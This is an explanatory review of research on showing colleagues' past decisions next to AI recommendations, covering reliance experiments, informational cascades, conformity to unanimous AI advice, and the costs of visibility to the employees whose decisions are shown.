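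This is the only result in the three experiments that looks like a real improvement, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis of 31 people who chose to click the button. The matching used characteristics such as age, education and the score on a short reasoning test, but people who ask for help may also be more careful in ways nobody measured. People who clicked also weren't much better than chance at knowing when to ask. Those with high-agreement peers requested an opinion on 51% of reviews when the AI was wrong and 47% when it was right.

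Showing a company's records only on request seems to avoid some of the harm, but most people in the experiment never asked to see them, including some who could have benefited.

Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the peer's agreement as a rough gauge of how good the AI was, without thinking harder about each review. They suggest showing the reason behind a second opinion, the "why" in the four Ws, so that readers have something to check. Their experiments didn't include these reasons.

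### Conversations and summaries of what peers decided

A past-use record describes a colleague's earlier case, but the peers in those experiments had judged the same review that was on the screen. Alsobay (2024), in *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, tested something closer to the summary count in the pricing mock-up. In a preregistered randomised experiment for a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he gave people advice from an algorithm over a series of decisions. He studied two kinds of social information: direct conversations with other people and summaries of peers' decisions.

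On average, neither kind had a direct effect on people's trust in the algorithm. Alsobay also detected no effect on how effectively people used its advice. This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that a company can improve decisions simply by letting staff see or discuss what their colleagues did.

Alsobay also varied whether people saw model explanations and feedback on their performance, and social information did change how both affected trust. The pricing screen puts a model explanation directly above colleagues' records, so a company that tests each alone can't assume that their effects will add up when it shows both.

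An average effect of zero could also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose summaries of peer decisions raised trust by half a point among people who had explanations and lowered it by half a point among people who had none. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be zero even though everyone's trust changed.

### Peers and an AI judging the same news

More recent experiments show other people's judgments alongside an AI's, but they vary the AI and show every participant the other people's judgments. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge health headlines, half of them true. Participants saw whether each earlier participant had thought the headline was true, with the opinion of a supposed expert inserted among these judgments. Some participants also saw an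 AI's verdict.

In two of the three experiments, the AI was always right. People who saw its verdicts were better at telling true headlines from false ones and less willing to share the false ones, even when peers and the expert could also influence them. In the third experiment, the AI was right either 80% or 55% of the time, and its wrong verdicts could mislead people.

Every participant saw earlier participants' judgments, so the experiments can't show whether seeing them helped. But the results do give a reason to expect peers' judgments to add little when the peers have seen the same AI. The AI influenced participants partly through those judgments, which it had already changed. Participants seemed to allow for this, giving their peers' opinions slightly less weight when most peers agreed with the AI. That is sensible, because peers who repeat the AI's verdict add hardly any evidence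 to it.

The same weakness affects colleagues' records, but not the second opinions in the film-review experiments, because those 34 workers judged the reviews alone.

### Promises of openness and ratings of trust

In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) tested something they called social transparency two years before Ehsan and colleagues published their proposal. They asked 320 people on Mechanical Turk to read two short descriptions of decisions made with an AI, one about planning meals for a customer and one about setting a prison sentence, and rate how much they trusted each process.

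The researchers varied seven features of each description, such as whether a human or the AI made the final decision. They conveyed social transparency in a single sentence. In the prison version, participants read that information about the prison terms recommended for other defendants either would or would not be available.

| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 4 | Information not available | Information available | Share of variance explained (partial η²) |
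|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Reliability | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| Technical competence | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Personal attachment | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. A description of how the AI had been trained and tested had a much larger effect, with a partial η² between 0.04 and 0.11, and so did using a model whose reasoning people could inspect. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for, after setting aside the effects of the other features.

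Participants never saw any of the promised information. They trusted the process slightly more because someone could look at the other decisions, whatever those were. This is a poor basis for trust by Liao and Sundar's test, because the promise would have raised the ratings equally for an AI with terrible recommendations.

Ashoori and Weisz also tested a different kind of information. They described what the AI had recommended for other people affected by it, while Ehsan and colleagues want to show how other users handled an AI's recommendations. One participant wanted this information so that the judge could check whether a sentence was consistent with others. That is a good reason, but checking consistency is closer to auditing the AI than to learning from colleagues. Nobody in the experiment had to make a decision, so it didn't test over-reliance or under-reliance.

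Evidence on transparency in general suggests treating weaker studies with caution. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) collected claims from published research about how transparency affects trust. Of 103 claims based on uncontrolled observation, 94 were that trust increased. Of 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight were that it increased and six that it didn't change. Several claims can come from the same paper, so the counts are rough, but they fit the difference between the enthusiastic interviews about the pricing screen and Alsobay's null result.

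### What recommender systems learned about persuasion

Film and music recommendation websites used other people's opinions to explain their suggestions long before anyone proposed this for workplace AI. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) asked users of the film website MovieLens how likely they would be to see a recommended film, and varied the explanation given for the recommendation. A simple chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film was among the most convincing explanations.

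But someone can be keen to see a film and then hate it. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, measured interest and enjoyment separately for music. They showed 237 people recommended artists, with different amounts of information about who else liked them. They asked how likely each person was to check out the artist, then asked for a rating after the person had listened to some songs. The social information had some influence on how likely people were to check out an artist, but that likelihood was only weakly related to how much they liked the music once they heard it.

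Information about other people can therefore persuade without helping anyone choose well. The same seems true of the decision to use an AI at all. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites work by Bogard and Shu, who found that people's reluctance to use an algorithm reversed when the social norm favoured using it, even without any improvement in the algorithm.

The rise in use of SalesCorp's pricing tool may have been persuasion of this kind.

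### Which parts of the display have been tested?

No single experiment described here includes everything on the pricing screen. The table matches each part of the screen to what participants saw.

| Part of the display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| What: a colleague's decision | One stranger's verdict on the same case, made without seeing the AI (Lu and colleagues) |
| Summary count | A summary of peers' decisions (Alsobay) |
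| Who | A label saying that the second opinion came from a person or from an AI, without a name or job title (Lu and colleagues) |
| Why: the rationale | Nothing in a written record, though people in Alsobay's conversations may have given reasons |
| When | Nothing |
| Outcome | No record of how a colleague's decision had turned out |

The experiments cover the parts that are easiest to show and leave out the written reasons and the outcomes. Reasons and outcomes could give a seller information the model lacks, so the weak results for bare verdicts don't settle whether a record like Jess's would help. The results do count against a simpler display that shows only who accepted the AI's advice and who rejected it.

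The two company deployments displayed closer to the full set of information, especially SecureCorp's, which included reasons and outcomes. But the companies mostly measured whether people used the tool, while the experiments that measured reliance properly used a much more limited display.

Raees and Papangelis's review shows a similar gap in research on appropriate reliance generally. Of its 22 studies, 20 used novices and only two used people with experience of the domain or of AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, adds that experiments usually leave out how people learn about a tool over time and from watching their peers use it.

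A company could close much of this gap without a large experiment. It could take old security alerts whose causes it now knows and ask analysts who never saw them to decide how to handle each one. One group would see only the AI's advice, another would also see colleagues' decisions, and a third would see all of this plus the reasons and outcomes. Because the company knows the right answers, it could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each group.

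A study would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each analyst handles 50 alerts, that takes at least 39 analysts per group, and somewhat more because one analyst's decisions tend to be alike. The main difficulty is choosing the alerts. Companies investigate some alerts much more thoroughly than others, so those with a known cause may be unusual, and results on them might not carry over to an ordinary day.

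## When does the display make users copy one another?

The people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed about the pricing screen worried about biases, most prominently groupthink, meaning that users would go along with whatever most of their colleagues had done. Some also expected users to follow a senior person or a friend. The peers in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiments judged each review alone, but colleagues at work would read one another's records before deciding, so a mistake could pass from one record to the next.

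A human resources manager thought the consequences would be much worse in hiring, which seems right. Suppose an AI ranks applicants, and recruiters can see that their colleagues turned down several people with long career gaps. If new recruiters do the same, the company never learns how those applicants would have performed, so nothing in its records contradicts the habit, whereas needless discounts would at least show up in the accounts.

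### Why people follow their colleagues

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because the others are probably right. In normative conformity, they go along to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval. *More Isn't Always Better* cites Asch's classic experiment, in which everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. On average, participants gave that wrong answer too in 37% of trials. They could see the right answer for themselves, so many of them were probably trying to fit in.

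People at work may also follow colleagues to share the blame. The security analyst who said that a colleague's similar decision "distributes the risk" was describing this motive. It differs from wanting to fit in, because an analyst who doesn't care what her colleagues think of her may still want someone to share the blame if something goes wrong.

Ehsan and colleagues count some of this influence as a benefit, because one colleague's rejection can give others the confidence to contest the AI. But the display may make it harder to be the first to dissent. If the records show ten acceptances and no rejections, an analyst who doubts the AI has to overrule ten colleagues as well as the software, and she will look worse if she turns out to be wrong.

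What would help depends on why analysts copy one another. An analyst who copies colleagues because they probably know more will stop when she gets better evidence. One who copies them for protection may continue even when she thinks they are wrong, and she needs different rules about blame, like the liability terms that SecureCorp renegotiated. A company could find out which motive is more common by asking analysts to judge some old alerts anonymously. If they copy just as much when nobody can blame them, they are probably treating the records as information.

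### How careful people end up copying a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a group can settle on the wrong answer even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in. An informational cascade starts when a person's best choice is to follow the people before her, whatever her own information suggests.

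Suppose a recurring security alert is equally likely to be harmless or a real threat, and analysts take turns deciding how to treat it. Each analyst investigates and reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. They can see earlier analysts' decisions but not their findings. This example does not yet include an AI.

Ana goes first and acts on her own finding. Ben goes second and can infer Ana's finding from her decision. If his finding agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he flips a coin.

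Suppose Ana and Ben both called the alert harmless, but Chloe, who goes third, investigates and finds signs of a threat. She knows that Ana's investigation pointed to a harmless alert and that Ben's probably did too, although he may have flipped a coin. Bayes' rule gives a 57% chance that the alert is harmless, so Chloe calls it harmless despite what she found. She would have done the same if her finding had agreed with theirs.

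Later analysts therefore can't tell from Chloe's decision what she found. The fourth analyst has the same evidence from earlier decisions as Chloe did, so he also ignores his own finding, as does everyone after him. If Ana and Ben had disagreed, their findings would have cancelled out, and Chloe would have relied on her own finding, as Ana did.

Now suppose the alert really is harmless. The probability that Ana and Ben both say so is

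$$0.7 \times \left(0.7 + \frac{0.3}{2}\right) = 0.595,$$

and the probability that they both call it a threat is

$$0.3 \times \left(0.3 + \frac{0.7}{2}\right) = 0.195.$$

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts again with the next two people. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If each person's own finding is right with probability $p$, the general formula is

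$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

An analyst working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps, but not by much. If eleven analysts each investigated without seeing one another's decisions and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. The analysts in the cascade investigated just as much, but most of their findings never reached anyone else.

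Cascades also start quickly. In this example, there is a 96% chance that one has begun after four decisions. Once one begins, further decisions add no evidence. If the first two analysts called the alert harmless and 198 others followed, the chance that they are right is still only 75%, but a reader who saw a count of 200 to nothing would probably feel almost certain. A count is also enough to start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people in their model need to know only the difference between the number who accepted and the number who rejected. Users could work out that difference from the summary count on the pricing screen.

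There is some evidence of similar behaviour outside the model. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), cites research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also describes experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect actions instead of their own information. In another experiment, people in several separate online music markets could see what others had downloaded, and the rankings of the same songs were only weakly correlated across markets. Two offices that use the same AI could similarly develop different habits, depending on who used it first.

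The model fits security alerts better than prices, because an analyst has only two options. A seller can charge any price, so her decision reveals more about what she knows. A small discount suggests a mild worry about the client, and a large one suggests a serious worry. According to the review, no cascade forms when people can choose from a continuous range and small changes in their information lead to small changes in their choices, because those choices keep revealing the information. A pricing tool should therefore display the price each colleague charged, because showing only "accepted" or "rejected" discards much of this evidence.

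Even so, people can still influence one another when they see numbers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked people to estimate quantities several times and showed some of them other people's estimates between rounds. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Participants in the pricing interviews also ended up with similar prices and higher confidence, and this experiment shows that both can happen without better judgment.

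### When every colleague has seen the same AI

Now suppose all the analysts see a recommendation from an AI that is right 80% of the time before they decide. Ana's own investigation disagrees with the AI. Since she is right only 70% of the time, the AI has a 63% chance of being right by Bayes' rule, and she accepts its advice. Ben and the other analysts are in the same position, so they accept it too.

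After ten acceptances, the chance that the AI is right is still 80%, because the acceptances only repeat the AI's answer. The eleventh analyst learns nothing from them, even though some of the first ten analysts probably had findings that contradicted the AI.

If two analysts had recorded that their own investigations contradicted the AI's recommendation, the chance that the AI was right would have fallen to 42%. An analyst who saw the recommendation and all ten independent findings would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 80% for one who saw the recommendation and ten acceptances. Even an AI with Atlas's reported accuracy of 92% would probably be wrong if three analysts' independent findings contradicted it and none supported it.

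A mediocre AI can leave the group worse off than having no AI. Suppose the AI is right 72% of the time, slightly more often than any single analyst, so everyone follows it and is wrong 28% of the time. Without the AI, the cascade would have been wrong only 25% of the time, because it would have combined the findings of at least two people. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the general point in their review that public information slightly more accurate than people's own can make later decisions worse. The case is narrow, because an AI that is right more than about 75% of the time would do better than the cascade.

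Real analysts sometimes overrule an AI, and some know much more than a 70% guess would suggest. Bob, the veteran in Ehsan's example, was certain that the ports belonged to a backup data centre. Someone like him can break a cascade because the others have little evidence to weigh against his. The risk of a cascade is greatest when each analyst has only a vague suspicion about an alert and sees no point in mentioning it.

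Colleagues' errors will also overlap if they don't follow the AI every time. They see the same explanation, which can mislead them all in the same way. A standard formula in survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the errors of $n$ people have an average correlation of $\rho$, an average of their judgments is about as reliable as one from

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With ten colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two people.

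The problem grows if the AI also learns from its users, as the tool at Ehsan's firewall company does. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents could learn the best behaviour for themselves, which carried a penalty and often failed, or they could copy another agent or an AI without penalty. The AI learned by matching the population's average.

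When agents could copy easily, about 58% of them behaved correctly in the long run, the same as when all of them had to learn for themselves. More agents copied, so fewer learned for themselves and noticed when the world had changed. The simulation extends a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988.

The simulated agents are far simpler than employees. They inherit their way of learning from agents that survive, whereas a company can tell some of its staff to keep investigating. Still, the simulation does suggest a danger in displaying past decisions. If attackers changed their methods while analysts relied on old records, and the AI trained on decisions that analysts had copied from those records, the AI would match the records but both would be out of date.

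### What unanimous advice does to people

*More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment on how people respond to unanimous advice from AIs rather than from other people. The 348 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing website, judged 50 short profiles each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the profiles and gave a written explanation.

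Three AIs led to more accurate answers than one for income and dating, but five gave no further benefit. The table shows how often participants with five advisers switched to the majority's answer when their first answer was different.

| | All five AIs agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

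A single dissenting AI made people significantly less likely to switch in decisions about reoffending and dating. For reoffending, it almost halved the rate of switching. The rate also fell for decisions about income, but not significantly.

Whether this is good depends on whether the majority was right. The next table shows results for people who saw three AIs.

| | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Switched to a correct majority: split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: split |
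|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When three AIs agreed on a wrong answer about income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only about a fifth of the time. Disagreement among the AIs helped participants resist bad advice but also made them reject good advice, as a second opinion did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

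The researchers didn't assign unanimous and split advice at random. The AIs agreed on some profiles and not others, and they were more accurate when they agreed, so following a unanimous panel was partly sensible. With five AIs, participants who had disagreed with the majority about reoffending ended up right 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 37% of the time when one AI dissented. Some of that gap is probably because the profiles the AIs disagreed on were harder.

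Participants reported little social pressure, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which is informational conformity, although another felt obliged to go along. The researchers also gave 88 new participants a panel of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

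A real colleague might exert more pressure than an AI with a photograph, because she may sit at the next desk or decide on a promotion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about informational conformity than about conformity driven by a desire to fit in or share blame, and it probably understates how strongly a display of colleagues' decisions could influence people with those motives.

### Asking for the user's judgment first

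The most direct remedy is to ask users what they think before they see the AI's recommendation or any records. There is only weak evidence that this helps them resist bad advice. Participants in the AI-panel experiment all answered first, and most still abandoned correct answers about income when three AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The medical students also answered first, and it didn't protect them. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat.

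The better reason to record users' judgments before they see the AI's advice is that later users can then see independent judgments, which are lost in a cascade. The display could show that six of ten analysts first thought an alert was harmless, alongside the analysts' final decisions.

People wouldn't have to be very stubborn for this to help. In the example with Ana and Ben, if people follow their own finding instead of flipping a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 25% to about 16%. This is because the first two decisions now reveal both people's findings. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about overconfidence, which can improve a group's decisions by making people rely more on their own information.

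The company could also hide the records of a new kind of alert until several people have judged it. In their original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if nobody sees the early decisions until a certain number of people have made them. However, the early analysts would get no help from the records. Judging an alert before seeing the records also takes time, so an analyst with 200 alerts a day might do it for a random 20. That would still give the company independent judgments without slowing down most of the work.

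### Showing dissent

A display could place one rejection next to the nine acceptances so that users don't miss it. The AI-panel results suggest that this would make people less likely to follow the majority, at least on some tasks, but also more likely to reject good advice. When the AIs split almost evenly, three against two, participants were no more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

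Displaying the dissenter's reason would be better, because a user can check it. Bob's comment about the backup data centre deserves a prominent place, while a rejection with no comment might need only a line. In the cascade model, analysts get stuck because they can see one another's decisions but not the findings behind them, and a written reason can convey a finding.

The reason a user records has to come from their own investigation. A record that says "accepted, same as Jess" adds nothing new, and a newcomer who counts it as a separate opinion will be too confident. A form could ask what the user found out independently and allow "nothing" as an answer. It could also ask people who accepted the advice for any doubts, since the display would otherwise show doubts only from those who rejected it.

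### Showing outcomes instead of counts

Outcomes can correct a mistake that colleagues keep copying, because an outcome doesn't depend on what anyone believed. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such outside information would help. In their calculation, 1,000 people decide in turn, each with information that is right 75% of the time, and everyone occasionally sees a new piece of equally reliable evidence.

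| Public evidence per 1,000 people, on average | Chance of being in the correct cascade |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One piece | 86% |
| Ten pieces | 98% |

Ten pieces of evidence are enough to overturn a cascade because the cascade itself is based on so little evidence. A company therefore needs only a few reliable outcomes that everybody can see, rather than the outcome of every decision.

Showing outcomes corrects over-reliance better than under-reliance. If sellers accept a recommended price that is too high, lost sales will eventually reveal the mistake, but if they keep rejecting a good price, it is never tested. A company could collect the missing outcomes by charging the tool's price on a few small deals chosen at random, or by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the alerts that analysts usually dismiss.

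This remedy would do little for someone who copies colleagues to avoid blame. In the model, one new fact can reverse the behaviour of hundreds of people. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing dissenters, which becomes harder to break as more people conform.

### Hiding rank

A senior colleague's record can start a cascade by itself. In the model, if the first person to decide is known to be slightly better informed than the others, they all follow her, and the group is only as accurate as she is. Jess's discount may have had a similar effect in the pricing interviews.

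Some courts guard against this by having members vote from most junior to most senior. According to the review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in this order, and courts in the US Navy still do something similar. Junior members give their views before they know what their superiors think, and the senior members, who vote last, are the most willing to disagree with a majority.

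A display could copy this by showing junior colleagues' records first, or by revealing job titles only after the user has entered a judgment. Removing rank altogether would be cruder because readers also use it to decide how much weight to give a comment. When SecureCorp replaced names with years of experience, readers could still defer to the most experienced person.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these options on a display of colleagues' decisions. Anonymity alone doesn't remove the influence, as the film-review experiments showed. Anonymity might reduce copying to avoid blame, since "an analyst with nine years' experience did the same" is a weaker excuse than naming the head of the department.

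### Explaining the AI better

Users might depend less on their colleagues if they understood the AI's advice. Two online experiments with 400 people in total tested this with investment decisions. In the first, 240 people saw an algorithm's recommendation with or without information about friends' choices, and with or without a detailed explanation of how the algorithm worked. Information about friends made people more willing to invest, but its effect was about 35% smaller when the algorithm was explained. The second experiment suggested that this was partly because people who got the explanation felt more in control of the decision.

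The experiments measured willingness to invest, not whether the investments were good. An explanation that makes people rely less on their friends may make them rely more on the algorithm, as explanations did for the medical students when the AI was wrong.

The more demanding remedies are probably easiest to use in hiring, because recruiters usually have days to decide. A company could require each interviewer to submit an assessment before seeing the AI's ranking, the other interviewers' views or anyone's job title. They could then read one another's reasons and discuss their disagreements, with the original assessments still on record.

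## What does it cost the people whose decisions are shown?

If recruiters record their own assessments before they see the AI's ranking, later readers get independent evidence. The company also gets a permanent record of each recruiter's first impressions, including the bad ones. Such records help readers make decisions, but the people whose decisions are shown risk embarrassment or blame and usually have to write the comments.

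### What the interviewees worried about

Some people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed about the pricing screen didn't want coworkers to see their past performance. Others feared that employers would force staff to share this information. A designer of cybersecurity tools asked, "do I really want this info about me?" and wondered who would see it and what they could do with it.

The senior security analyst who thought the records would help with audits also saw "a dark side" in organisations that like to watch their staff. The analyst's own company focused on the problem and not the person, but the analyst didn't assume that other companies would. Companies sometimes punish people for following an AI. SecureCorp fired Julie for closing ports on Atlas's advice, and a display of past decisions would have shown her mistake to all her colleagues.

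Most of the sellers welcomed complete visibility, including names and profile pictures, while many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns. A designer of oncology software recalled phone calls in which health professionals said that not everybody at their practice was willing to talk about their work. She expected disputes if everyone had access to the outcomes.

One likely reason for the difference is that a lost sale is routine, while a bad outcome for a patient can lead to a lawsuit. But the interviews included few sellers and only one doctor, and none of the interviewees appeared on the screen themselves. They were reading about Jess's discount, and sellers who like seeing Jess's name may feel differently about having their own lost bids listed.

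### Who does the writing?

A good comment takes one person time to write and saves time for others. Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, described this problem in the 1980s. A shared calendar helps a manager who wants to call a meeting only if everyone else keeps their own calendars up to date, and most of them rarely call meetings. If they stop updating them, the shared calendar is no use to the manager either.

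Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their display. The oncology designer said that doctors who give feedback to a system are "giving you work for free", and that the system can break if they don't. An analyst who handles 200 alerts a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes writing if she took a minute to explain each decision. Explaining only the 20 decisions where she overruled the AI would take 20 minutes, but most of the benefit would still go to other people.

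The people with the most to contribute may have the least reason to do it. At SalesCorp, junior sellers wanted to see what senior colleagues had done with the tool's prices, but a senior seller would probably learn little from a trainee's comments. If the company gives her its biggest clients because she knows their quirks, writing them down could also make her easier to replace.

Yet SalesCorp's sellers added over 400 entries to the shared spreadsheet in a week. The entries were short, and because teammates served the same clients, a seller who wrote a comment could hope to read a useful one soon afterwards. The "+1" votes also gave writers a little credit.

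Staff at the same company were much less willing to do other paperwork. *Charting The Sociotechnical Gap in XAI* describes how they pushed back when the researchers proposed new questionnaires about the company's AI tools. One product manager asked who would agree to new work before finding out how far the existing processes could go. People seem to contribute when doing so takes seconds and they expect something in return.

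The total of 400 entries doesn't show how many sellers wrote them. If a tenth of the sellers wrote nearly all of them, a newcomer would be learning the habits of colleagues who like writing comments, who may not be the best at pricing.

### Do people decide differently when others can see?

Records are useful as evidence only if they show what people would have done unobserved. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) combined a field experiment with reports from observers who took part in the work at a factory in China, then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. He concluded that keeping workers under observation can reduce their performance, because they hide what they are doing through codes and other methods that take extra effort. He also found that giving them some privacy can raise performance under certain conditions.

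Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) reports Bernstein's finding that employees who felt exposed in workplaces designed for openness hid anything that departed from the norm to avoid having to explain it, and sometimes stopped experimenting altogether. This would be a serious problem for social transparency, because the most informative records are of unusual decisions, such as Bob's decision to ignore the firewall tool. An analyst who dislikes explaining herself could follow the AI's advice, or quietly work around it and record nothing.

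The assembly workers had no AI to consult, so the factory study can't show how visibility affects reliance on AI. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, a website for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After choosing a category, each worker saw the answer of an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to that answer.

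The workers knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the company would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching private | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
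| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (not significant) |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers followed the AI less when someone could see them do it, and their accuracy fell. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated overruling a random 14% of the switches made by the group that switched privately. The simulated workers gained 20.4 percentage points of accuracy from the AI, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the group whose switches were visible.

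The workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each person would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again, but they still expected a penalty for switching. Almog told some of them that the specialist already had assurances about their good record on Upwork, but this made no difference. Several workers said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

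Almog then tested whether it was reasonable to expect a penalty. He asked 93 of the workers he had rehired to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if the person he paired them with did well. On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

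His mathematical model shows what such a penalty does to someone who wants a good score. If nobody sees her switches, she should take the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is lower than the AI's chance of being right, $\kappa$. If evaluators penalise switching, she should do it only when her confidence is below

$$\kappa - \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for switching divided by the reward for accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time when it disagrees with her. With the scores above, the threshold falls from 85% to 0.85 − 0.36, or 49%. A worker who is 60% sure of her own answer would then keep it, although switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 points.

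Colleagues who read a pricing display usually don't decide whether the people shown in it keep their jobs. But Almog (2025) found that concern about how others saw them led people to disregard an AI's advice and do worse, even in a companion experiment without financial consequences. Almog also cites research showing that judges change how they use algorithmic recommendations when they face more public scrutiny.

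Visibility could also push people to follow an AI more. In Almog's model, someone whose evaluators reward switching will switch too often. Many of the interviewees' employers required them to use an AI and made it hard to overrule, so it may be safer for them to be on record as accepting its advice. At SecureCorp, use of Atlas rose sharply after the company started displaying colleagues' decisions, but the company had also changed its liability rules.

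Following the AI less left Almog's workers worse off because the AI was far more accurate than they were. With a poor AI, following it less would have helped. If a display makes people follow the AI more or less than they otherwise would, the records become a worse guide to what they really thought of its advice. A company could measure the effect on decisions by showing them to colleagues in a random half of its teams and comparing how often the two halves accept the AI's recommendations.

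### Do colleagues think less of people who use AI?

Almog's workers had reason for concern. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people in total. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier summary of three experiments, reports that employees who got help from an AI came across as lazier than those who got help from another source or no help at all.

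People can be judged less competent for using AI even when their work is just as good. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical computer code. Those who believed an engineer had written it with AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. A display that shows who accepted the AI's advice could therefore make some colleagues look less competent than others, even if they all made the same decision.

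Doctors may have particular reason to worry about others seeing that they used AI. Almog cites a study in which physicians read descriptions of colleagues who relied on generative AI and judged those colleagues' clinical skills to be weaker. This could make healthcare staff reluctant to appear in records of AI use even when nobody has made a mistake.

The penalty may be smaller for a tool that everyone has to use. In Reif and colleagues' hiring task, only people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that knowing who uses AI reveals less about people as using it becomes standard practice. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised others much less for using AI on practical or technical tasks than on social ones.

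But Almog's evaluators had all used the same AI on the same technical task, and they still marked down people who switched to its answers more often. In a workplace where everyone uses the tool, colleagues can still compare how often each person needed it, and the display makes that easy.

### Comments written to be defensible

People can also protect themselves through the reasons they give. Researchers writing in Harvard Business Review in 2026 followed recruiters at a consumer goods company, seed experts at a biotechnology company, and loan officers at a large German bank, whom they observed for six years. Employees who had to explain an AI's decisions usually reinterpreted or reframed its outputs, and sometimes hid them, to protect their professional role and credibility. How they did this depended on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince.

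A seller who gives a discount because she needs one more sale to meet her quota is unlikely to say so in a comment under the price, where her manager can read it. She might write instead that the client was an important long-term customer, which may be true. Jess's comment about Scout gives the same kind of reason, and a reader can't tell whether it was the real one.

Suppose 30 of every 100 discounts go to clients in real difficulty and the other 70 help sellers meet their quotas. If sellers comment honestly, readers can tell the two apart. But if sellers also write that the client was in difficulty for half of the 70, readers will see 65 such comments, of which only 30 (46%) are true. A newcomer who believes them all will think discounts go to clients in difficulty more than twice as often as they do. If the company trains the AI on the comments, the AI will learn the same mistake.

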